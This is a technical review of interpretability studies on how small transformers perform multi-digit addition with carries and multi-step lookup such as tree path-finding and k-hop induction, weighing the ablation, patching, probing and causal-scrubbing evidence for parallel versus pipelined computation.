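The answer is 100003. Replacing the final 8 with a 4 makes the answer 099999, so a single input digit can change all six answer digits.

A column passes on a carry if its two digits sum to 10 or more, and doesn't if they sum to 8 or less. If they sum to 9, it passes on whatever carry it receives. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more, 45 to 8 or less, and 10 to 9. The next column to the right therefore determines the carry into a column 90% of the time, and the leading digit of the answer depends on the units pair in only one in 10,000 random five-digit questions. Average accuracy on random questions would barely show whether a model can handle a carry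 that depends on the units pair in this way.

A transformer doesn't have to add from right to left, as people do. The carry into column $i$ is 1 exactly when the parts of the two numbers to the right of that column add up to at least $10^i$. A single head could in principle weight each digit by its place value and leave the comparison to the feed-forward layer, though for the ten-thousands column it would have to distinguish 9,999 from 10,000. A model that writes its answer from the left can also use the digits it has already written. The leading 1 implies that the nine in the next column received a carry, and the same reasoning applies down the row, so only the first digit requires looking along the whole row of nines.

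### One layer and three heads

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* studies a one-layer, three-head model trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit addition questions. The paper concludes that the model divides addition into parallel streams, one for each answer digit.

From the "=" sign onwards, the three heads attend to neighbouring digit pairs and move one column to the right with each new token. For the thousands digit, the proposed algorithm is:

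1. One head supplies the sum of the thousands pair, ignoring carries, which has ten possible values.
2. Another reports whether the hundreds pair carries, sums to nine, or does neither.
3. The last reports whether the tens pair carries.
4. The feed-forward layer maps the $10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$ combinations to an answer digit.

The paper acknowledges that the fourth step is a conjecture. It also doesn't explain the first two answer digits in detail, although the model learns them faster and uses its heads differently for them.

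Removing heads one at a time supports the division of labour. On questions without carries, replacing one head's output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. The main text identifies the important head as the third, but a table in the appendix identifies it as the middle one and gives somewhat different losses. Both versions indicate that a single head supplies the digit sum. The case also requires showing that removing a carry head raises the loss on questions with carries but not on the rest.

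The paper's position-by-position removals are weaker evidence for separate streams than they seem. Removing all heads at one position mainly damaged one answer digit, but this would happen in any one-layer model, because what a head writes at one position affects only the token predicted there. At the position that predicts the ten-thousands digit, for example, 97 test questions had only that digit wrong, and the next most common error pattern occurred 7 times.

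The same limit explains why the model does nothing useful before the "=" sign. An earlier result would be useless because there is no second layer to move it to the position where the model would use it. The paper instead describes an early start as feasible and suggests that training may favour a compact algorithm.

Each stream in this model is a position rather than a head, and all the streams use the same three heads. Training determined which digits each head reads and what it contributes. Training could not have produced a pipeline of heads, so the study shows how the model divides the work, but not that it would form streams if a pipeline were also possible.

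### The carries it misses

The algorithm uses only the two columns to the right, so it should fail when a carry reaches two neighbouring columns that both sum to nine, as in 445 + 555 = 1000. The researchers predicted this failure from the algorithm and then confirmed it. A second one-layer model, with a different random start and optimiser, had the same weakness.

The prediction also implies an error rate. In a five-digit question, there are three places where two neighbouring nines can receive a carry. Each case has a probability of about $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 0.5%, and the exact total after allowing for overlaps is 1.35%. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports a one-layer baseline that got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26%, which is close to the predicted rate if the questions were random. The small difference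 could come from the first two answer digits, whose algorithm is unknown.

The paper's example of the failure fits less well. According to the paper, the one-layer model answers 555 + 446 with 0901, which is the result of computing each carry from only the next column to the right. A model that did this would get about 17% of random five-digit questions wrong.

### What separate loss curves show

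The other main argument for streams comes from the training loss. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* plots the loss for each answer digit separately, and the curves differ clearly. The model learns the units digit much sooner than the others. For the thousands digit, the loss on questions without a carry falls before the loss on questions with one. The paper takes the curves as a sign that the model learns each digit semi-independently. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) interprets its own curves for five-digit addition the same way.

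This inference is weak because the curves would also separate if one digit became learnable only after another. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a six-layer model with six heads per layer that added four numbers of up to three digits. The model learned the digits from the highest place to the lowest, even when it had to write the units first.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on answers whose thousands digit was random. If the model learned each digit independently, it would still learn the other three, but its error rates on them stayed near chance. Random labels can disrupt training in other ways, so the researchers also trained a model on correct answers without penalizing errors on the thousands digit. Error rates on the three lower digits still stayed near 90%, the rate for random guessing.

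Zhao and colleagues suggest that the carry makes the lower digits easier to learn. One input digit in the units column gives no information about the units digit of the answer unless the carry is known, because the other digits are random. For example, if the units column carries when two numbers are added and one of its digits is 1, the other must be 9 and the answer digit must be 0. They suggest that a model that has learned the high digits already represents something about the carry, so it can learn patterns like this.

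The result does not show that the digits in the one-layer model depended on each other. That model learned the units digit first, added only two numbers and had far less capacity. A model may also need the training signal from one digit to learn another, but not need the first digit's result once it is trained. Loss curves therefore can't establish how a trained model computes its answer, and Zhao and colleagues did not look inside their models.

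### Adding a second layer

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can read sums and carries that the first layer has computed. Kruthoff (2024) trained such models on three-digit addition in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, using two heads per layer and six random starts. All reached perfect accuracy, which his one-layer models never did.

In the two-layer models, the first layer grouped the digit pairs by whether they summed to at least 10. The second layer's attention then grouped the questions by whether a column needed a carry, and the final feed-forward layer added the carry. The one-layer models never formed the second grouping.

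Removing the final feed-forward layer reduced accuracy on the hundreds digit to 14% on questions where only the tens digits summed to 10 or more. Adding 1 to the model's output by hand corrected the other 86%. Columns that needed no carry stayed at least 89% correct. This is good evidence that the final feed-forward layer adds the carry.

The evidence about heads is less clear. In each model, Kruthoff found one second-layer head that mattered more than the other. Without it, the model still added every carry it should, but it also added many that it shouldn't. On questions without carries, the tens digit was right only 31% of the time and one too high otherwise. Kruthoff concludes that the head helps decide where a carry belongs. But he removed it by setting its output to zero, which may itself have pushed the model towards adding a carry. The results also varied widely between runs.

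Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, nearly all with two or three layers and three or four heads per layer. Sixteen only add, seven only subtract and 23 do both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions, including 27 that can add. To reach this accuracy, the researchers made rare cases such as long carries much more common in training. The results for some of the models that only add, all with three heads per layer, are:

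| Digits | Layers | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

Using four or five heads in a single layer did not solve the problem, and neither did adding training examples with long carries. Two layers with only two heads each also failed. A second layer clearly helps in practice, but the one-layer controls don't prove that the task needs one, since a single head could in principle compare place values.

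### Finding the sums and carries

Each node in this study is a head or feed-forward layer at one position. Quirke and colleagues first analysed their trained models, then worked out an exact algorithm to explain the structure they had found. The algorithm uses the digit sum of each column, a carry label for each column (yes, no, or uncertain if the sum is nine), and a resolved carry that replaces every "uncertain" with yes or no. It combines two labels by keeping the left one unless it is uncertain, in which case it takes the right one.

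An automated search then looked for nodes that could do each job. A candidate had to attend to the right digits, be at a suitable position and, for the carry labels, produce outputs that formed three clusters. It also had to come after any nodes whose results it depended on, and removing it had to have the expected effect. All 27 accurate models that can add had nodes for every required job, although the heads that did a given job differed between models.

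The researchers also tested whether the nodes they had found were enough to do the addition. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 nodes and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random nodes instead. When they used outputs from other questions as replacements, the model with the original 48 nodes retained only 62%. These nodes do most of the computation, but the others contribute more than a constant output.

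The paper's step-by-step description of the five-digit model can't be entirely right about which nodes read from which, though. In it, a first-layer head at the "=" sign combines carry results that other first-layer nodes computed at earlier positions. But a first-layer head can read only the embeddings, so either it works out those carries from the digits itself or the second layer combines them. Requiring a result to appear at a later position than its inputs doesn't guarantee that the node computing it can read those inputs.

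These two-layer models also cannot use the schoolbook method of carrying from one column to the next within a single pass. Two layers let a later head use an earlier head's output only once, and carrying through twelve nines this way would take many such steps. Either the second layer must gather information from many columns at once, or the first layer must already have combined several of them.

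### Flipping one carry

To see how the carry reaches the answer, Quirke and colleagues looked more closely at four models for six- and eight-digit arithmetic, two that only add and two that also subtract. They swapped activations between questions that differ in the carry that determines a particular answer digit.

The sum 55555 + 44448 = 100003 illustrates a good swap. In 55551 + 44442 = 099993, the units digit of the answer is still 3, but the units column no longer carries. Copying the carry information from this sum into the first should turn the affected 0 into a 9. The control is 55559 + 44444, which also equals 100003 and has the same carry but different units digits, so copying from it should change nothing.

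In the four models, swaps of this kind flipped only the affected answer digit, and swaps that left the carry unchanged did not flip it. The researchers also used path patching to follow the carry from individual nodes to where the model combines it with the digit sum. They rate their confidence in the path-patching result as medium.

Each column's own carry appears early, at the position of its digits, as a yes-or-no signal. The model resolves the carry across several columns only later, when it is about to write the answer. Linear probes found a delay of two tokens in five- and six-digit models and three tokens in eight-digit ones. This conflicts with the algorithm the paper first presents, which removes all uncertainty by the "=" sign.

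The early yes-or-no signal also can't cover every case, because a pair of digits that sums to nine needs a third label. The three clusters suggest that the model represents this label somewhere, but the swaps confirm only the carry signal.

When Quirke and colleagues gradually changed the input to the final combining step from "no carry" to "carry", the output jumped from one digit to the next instead of changing smoothly. This happened in models for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits. Their results don't show later layers correcting an earlier estimate of the answer, although they describe the carries as "progressively refined". A late decision based on several column carries explains the results just as well.

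### One carry, several routes

Removing any single node had little effect, but removing all the nodes with the same function had a much larger one, and the gap grew with the number of digits. The main text concludes that no single node is necessary. However, an appendix describes two nodes in the five-digit model as necessary, perhaps because it counts a node as necessary if removing it causes even a few wrong answers.

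The clearest example comes from subtraction in a six-digit model that can both add and subtract. The map of its useful nodes had missed several last-layer heads because each one seemed dispensable. These heads deliver the borrow, subtraction's counterpart of the carry. Swapping their outputs as a group flipped the answer digit every time, but swapping one head's output had almost no effect. Adding about ten missed nodes to the map brought subtraction accuracy to at least 94% of its normal level. The weak effect of swapping a single head could be due to self-repair or simply to several heads delivering the same signal.

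Redundancy also makes the boundary between streams harder to see. In one five-digit model, a head at the last question digit affected three answer digits, while each node after the "=" sign affected only one. The answer digits therefore share the early carry work, and the computation splits into separate streams only near the end.

Quirke and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The close causal analysis covers only four models, and the maps of the larger ones are less complete. With many digits, probes can't reliably show where the carry comes from. They also haven't shown that any single head selects the column that decides a carry. The tests of whether the mapped nodes are enough used one training run per model.

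The results for small models trained on addition with plenty of long carries do not cover large language models, where the evidence points in a different direction. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) summarises recent work as suggesting that transformers do not learn a genuine carry mechanism. That work covers pretrained language models, which use many rules of thumb in their feed-forward layers, and small models trained on multiplication, so it does not contradict the addition results.

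### A verdict for each part

| Part of the computation | Verdict | Supporting test | Test still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing each digit pair | Parallel | Removing single heads in the one-layer model; node search in 27 deeper models | Removing the sum nodes while checking that the carry signals survive |
| Finding each column's own carry | Parallel across columns | Activation swaps in four models | The same swaps in the other accurate models, with nines tested separately |
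| Resolving a carry across nines | Pipeline, resolved late | Swaps that flip only the deciding carry, with path patching | Identifying which head selects the deciding column; changing an answer digit already written to see whether the model uses the shortcut |
| Delivering the carry to the answer | Several redundant routes | Removing nodes singly and as a group | Recording how the other heads respond when one is removed |
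| Adding the carry to the digit sum | Final step of the pipeline, in a feed-forward layer | Kruthoff's removal of that layer; the step-like response in five sizes of model | Testing the 60 proposed combinations in the one-layer model |
| Producing separate answer digits | Shared work first, separate streams after "=" | Removing nodes position by position in two-layer models | Cutting the shared connections to one answer digit at a time |

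## A worked case in multi-step lookup and path finding

In multi-digit addition, the digits next to a column usually determine its carry. Each step of a multi-step lookup, however, depends on the result of the previous step, which seems to require a pipeline. Small models trained on such tasks do build pipelines, but they also do much of the work in parallel at other positions in the prompt.

### Finding a path in a tree

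In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges, each as a parent followed by a child, then gives the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The model must write every node on the way from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one head each, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 random trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The training set contained a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so the model can't have memorised its answers.

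The hard decisions are at nodes with two children, where the model has to choose the child that leads to a goal that may be many edges away. The model searches up from the goal, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. This is easier than searching down from the root because every node except the root has exactly one parent, while a downward search would have to follow both branches at every fork.

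Take a small tree with the edges F→G, C→F, D→H, R→C and R→D. The goal is G and the root is R, so the model has to choose between C and D. In layer 1, the head copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of G in the edge list now also holds F. At the final position, where the model must predict the next node, the heads work as follows:

| Layer | What the head does at the final position | Nodes found so far |
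|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal | G |
| 2 | Attends to G in the edge list and copies its parent | G, F |
| 3 | Attends to F in the edge list and copies its parent | G, F, C |
| 4 | Attends to C in the edge list and copies its parent | G, F, C, R |

The climb has now reached R, the path's current node, so the next step is C, the node found just before R. After writing C, the model climbs from G again, with one fewer edge to cover.

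Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb *deduction heads*. If the prompt contains the pair A B and one of them later looks up B, it returns A. An induction head instead returns B when given A.

Linear probes support the account of layer 1. A probe at the child's position identified the edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before that layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the score reached only 0.19, because the child comes later in the prompt and a position can't attend to later tokens. The score of a probe for the goal at the path positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

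The head in layer 2 depends on layer 1 in two ways. Its query contains the goal that the first head copied to the final position, and its value contains the parent that the first head copied to the child's position. Brinkmann and colleagues call this key composition, as in an induction head, but "query composition" seems a better name because their formula for the second head's attention puts the first head's output on the query side and plain token embeddings on the key side.

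### Causal scrubbing

Reading the weights becomes impractical after layer 2, because the heads also affect each other through the feed-forward layers. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore tested the later heads with *causal scrubbing*, a method that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. A hypothesis about what a component computes also predicts which inputs should give it equivalent outputs. The experimenter replaces the component's output with its output on another such input, then measures how much of the model's performance survives:

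$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacement, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss from giving every token the same probability. A score of 1 means the replacement left the loss unchanged, and 0 means the model then did no better than random guessing.

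The hypothesis is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. In the small tree, the head in layer 3 writes C, two edges above G. Its output should therefore be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where C is two edges above the goal, even if the rest of that tree is different.

With $L$ layers, the deduction heads can climb at most $L - 1$ edges, or five in this model. For paths up to that length, scrubbing recovered close to 100% of performance. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described the first four heads well, but scrubbing either of the last two made the model confidently predict wrong nodes, so those two heads must be doing something else on these paths.

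The scale makes partial recovery look better than it is. The model has a vocabulary of 35 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of $\ln 35 \approx 3.56$. Suppose its normal loss is 0.05. If scrubbing destroyed all knowledge of the goal but the model still chose at random between the current node's two children, its loss would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the score would be

$$\frac{0.69 - 3.56}{0.05 - 3.56} \approx 0.82.$$

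A recovery of 82% could thus mean that the model can no longer determine which way to go, but a recovery near 100% rules this out.

A perfect score still doesn't prove that the head matters. If no later component uses a head's output, replacing that output never changes the answer, so every hypothesis about the head passes. On a path of two edges, for example, the heads in layers 5 and 6 might write almost anything without affecting the answer. Swapping in the head's output for a different node, as in the earlier test of a layer's role, would show whether the answer depends on it.

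### Climbing from several places at once

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, but the model can climb only five edges up from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues found that while the model climbs from the goal at the final position, it also climbs from other nodes at other positions in the prompt, which they call *register tokens*. Some register tokens are commas, and others are parent nodes that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere, so the model can use these positions as working memory.

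The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes can't depend on where the path should end. Instead, they depend mostly on the token's position. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. Many of the resulting path segments will be useless for a given goal, but some will lie on the right path.

Suppose the path has eight edges and runs from the root, $n_0$, to the goal, $n_8$. After four layers, the final position holds $n_8$, $n_7$, $n_6$ and $n_5$. If a register token happened to start from $n_5$, it now holds $n_5$, $n_4$, $n_3$ and $n_2$. Because both hold $n_5$, the final position can attend to the register token in layer 5 and copy its nodes. One more step in layer 6 reaches $n_1$, the node the model must output. Without the register token, the final position would have reached only $n_3$ by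 layer 6.

To check that the pieces exist, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to read them from the register tokens after layer 4. It reached an F1 score of 92.8% on new examples. They took the probe's labels from the model's attention by tracing which nodes each register token had copied from, so the result confirms that the copied information is present and linearly readable, but not that the model uses it.

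Patching provides that evidence. At forks where the model had to choose between children, the researchers replaced the register tokens' vectors after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five. At greater distances, it clearly reduced the logit difference, as expected if the model needs the extra pieces only when climbing from the goal isn't enough.

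The model also relies on its last two heads, which implement a simple heuristic for avoiding dead ends. They attend to every edge except those that start at the current node, and each edge they attend to raises the logit of its parent and lowers the logit of its child. They also lower the logits of nodes already on the path.

In the small tree with R as the current node, suppose each edge raises its parent's logit by 1 and lowers its child's by 1. F gains 1 as the parent of G and loses 1 as the child of C, so it stays at 0. The leaves G and H each fall to −1. C and D each gain 1 as parents and lose nothing, because the heads skip the edges from R. The rule therefore narrows the choice to C and D but leaves them tied. If D had no children, it would stay at 0 and C would have the highest logit, even though the rule uses no information about the goal.

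This works well on long paths because they leave few nodes for side branches. A path with 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, so most wrong turns lead quickly to a leaf. High accuracy on long paths is therefore weak evidence that the model traced the whole path. In a further scrubbing test, Brinkmann and colleagues left untouched what the last two heads read from the edge list and the register tokens. This recovered most of the performance at all path lengths.

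The model works sequentially across layers and in parallel across positions. Each step of a climb depends on the previous layer's result, but climbs at different positions are independent until the last layers merge them. A study limited to paths of up to four edges would have found only the single climb from the goal, and patching the register tokens in that study would have wrongly suggested that they do nothing.

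The architecture partly determined this result. Each layer has only one head, so no second head can do separate work at the same position, and parallel climbs can only happen at different positions. The analysis also covers only one trained model. It was trained on shuffled edge lists, but the researchers analysed only lists that start with the edges nearest the leaves and work up to the root. They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

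### Doubling the reach with each layer

Merging pieces of a path lets a model take more steps than it has layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied how far this can go, using a multi-step lookup task they call *k-hop induction heads*. In one hop, the model does what an induction head does. It finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. The next hop starts from there. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The last "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

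Taking one hop per layer would require about $k$ layers. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with one head per layer and a fixed width can do it with only

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, which is six for 16 hops. The trick is to let every position prepare a shortcut. Once each position knows where one hop leads, it can look at that place and copy the shortcut stored there, which gives it a two-hop shortcut. Repeating this gives shortcuts of four, eight and 16 hops.

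They also show that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, but this result depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture concerns many machines with limited memory that must tell one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$. It holds that they need a number of communication rounds that grows with $\log N$. If the conjecture is false, the lower bound loses its support, but the six-layer solution for 16 hops still works. The bound also applies only when the model's width times its number of heads per layer grows more slowly than $k$. (Muşat's bound for the retrieval problem is logarithmic too, but relies on different assumptions.)

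Trained models showed a similar pattern. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers and four heads per layer on sequences of 100 tokens, with questions that required between 0 and 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for up to eight, and six for all 16. By the formula, four layers could handle seven hops and five could handle 15, so the trained models fell somewhat short of what is possible. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but added many more parameters.

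To see how the models did it, Sanford and colleagues compared each head's attention map with an ideal map in which every position attends to the place exactly $j$ hops away. Their measure of similarity is 1 only if the two maps are identical. For one 16-hop input, they show the following matches in the six-layer model:

| Layer | Hops away in the theoretical solution | Hops away in the trained model |
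|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | Previous token |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 |

The distances grow roughly, but not exactly, as doubling would predict. A head may also gain more information than its attention map shows, since a head that attends to a position eight hops away could copy a result that came from eight hops further on. The matches were similar when averaged over ten inputs. On the 16-hop task, a four-layer model got 61% of the tokens wrong, and no head after layer 2 matched any of the ideal maps well.

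This evidence is weaker than the tree study's, because Sanford and colleagues compared attention maps without intervening on the heads. A head's role also varied with the question. One head in layer 6 attended one, three, five or seven hops away, depending on how many hops the question required.

The six-layer model's method also depended on the amount of training data. It learned something close to doubling when it saw new examples at every training step, but when it had only 1,000 training examples, its attention maps showed a simpler method for three-hop questions, with one hop in each of layers 4, 5 and 6. A four-layer model trained on the same examples took hops in only two layers and did poorly on three-hop questions. Two models with the same architecture and task can therefore both be pipelines but divide the steps differently between their layers.

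### Keeping intermediate results apart

By layer 4 in the small tree, the final position holds G, F and C in a single vector. The next head has to look up C without confusing it with the other two. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, explain how a model can do this. Each head writes through its own output weights, so each result ends up in a different set of directions in the residual stream. They call each set a *buffer*.

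Their task is a forward lookup. The prompt lists pairs such as A B and B C, gives a starting token, and asks for the token a fixed number of steps along. When the model has more layers than the task has steps, the first layer joins each pair and every later layer takes one step. For a later head to work, its query should read what the previous head wrote, and its key should read what the first head wrote. In the notation used earlier, this requires

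$$\big(W_{OV}^{\text{previous}}\big)^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{first}} \approx I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Two tokens then match strongly only if they are the same token.

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer model with one head per layer on two-step questions. As the model's accuracy rose, its weights came closer to satisfying this condition. It correctly answered all test questions with familiar tokens and more than 82% of those that included a token it had never seen in training. The result on unseen tokens makes sense because the condition does not depend on which token the model is looking up.

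They also built an eight-layer model by setting its weights according to the same principle, without training. They gave it 10,000 dimensions to keep the buffers from interfering. It solved seven-step examples with the pairs in forward, reverse and random order. Like a compiled model, it could serve as a control with a known pipeline.

A four-layer model solved four-step questions. If layer 1 only joins the pairs and every other layer takes one step, four layers allow only three steps. The trained model took two steps in its second layer. One head can't do two lookups in a row at one position, so these steps must happen at different positions. From the second layer on, the model also matched pieces of information by their positions in the prompt instead of by their tokens.

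### How many steps fit into a given number of layers?

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the limit that this kind of parallel lookup implies in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*. In their simplified account, layer 1 joins each pair. In every later layer, a position receives everything held by any earlier position that shares a token with it. They assume the residual stream has enough room to keep all this information separate.

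The bounds follow from how fast the joined stretches grow. After layer 1, each stretch contains one step of the chain. If every stretch joins with one neighbour per layer, the stretches double in length. If the order of the pairs allows a stretch to join with a neighbour at each end, they triple. The final position adds one stretch in each layer after the first, so the maximum number of steps with $L$ layers lies between

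$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{L-2} = 2^{L-1} - 1$$

and

$$1 + 3 + 9 + \dots + 3^{L-2} = \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}.$$

| Layers | One step per layer after the first | Doubling | Tripling, with the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 121 |

The numbers for doubling match the largest $k$ that the formula of Sanford and colleagues allows. Tripling doesn't contradict their lower bound, because the number of layers still grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

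The three-layer case shows why the order of pairs in the prompt matters. Suppose the chain is A→B→C→D→E and the question starts from A. In layer 2, the final position reads the pair A B and then holds B. If the pair C D comes after both B C and D E, its position can read both pairs in layer 2 and then holds B, C, D and E. In layer 3, the final position uses B to match this stretch and retrieves E, completing four steps. Otherwise, no position holds both B and E before layer 3.

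Tian and colleagues found this pattern in a trained three-layer model. It answered every three-step question correctly, but only 46.1% of four-step questions. Its accuracy on four-step questions was about 90% when the third pair came after the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise. A random order meets this condition one third of the time, which would give an overall accuracy of about 43%, close to the measured value. Five-step questions should be impossible for three layers, and accuracy on them was 25.1%. This is similar to the accuracy on four-step questions in an unfavourable order, so the model was probably guessing in both cases.

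The agreement is impressive, but most of the evidence comes from three-layer models because deeper ones are harder to train to their limit. The bounds also describe what the architecture can do, which training may not reach. In the tree study, the six-layer model climbed only one edge per layer from the goal and relied on register tokens and a rule of thumb for the rest. The bounds for single chains don't apply exactly to trees, but the model's main climb was much shorter than the 31 steps that doubling would allow on a chain.

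### Why doubling is still sequential

In a model that takes 16 hops in six layers, later heads depend on earlier ones just as much as in a model that needs a layer for every hop. The 16-hop result needs eight-hop shortcuts, which need four-hop shortcuts, and so on down to single hops. Similarly, a knockout tournament with 16 players fits 15 matches into four rounds because the matches in each round run in parallel, but each round needs the winners of the previous one.

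Comparing the number of steps with the number of layers therefore can't rule out a pipeline or show which positions do the computation. If the model takes one hop per layer, only the final position needs to do anything after layer 1, and the other positions keep their joined pairs. Doubling requires those other positions to keep building shortcuts.

Removing the heads' outputs at every position except the last, from layer 2 onwards, would distinguish a model that takes one hop per layer from one that uses doubling. The joined pairs from layer 1 would remain, so the one-hop-per-layer model should still find the answer, while the doubling model should fail on long chains. The test has to include long chains because neither model needs the removed outputs on one-hop questions. Similarly, the register tokens in the tree model mattered only on long paths.
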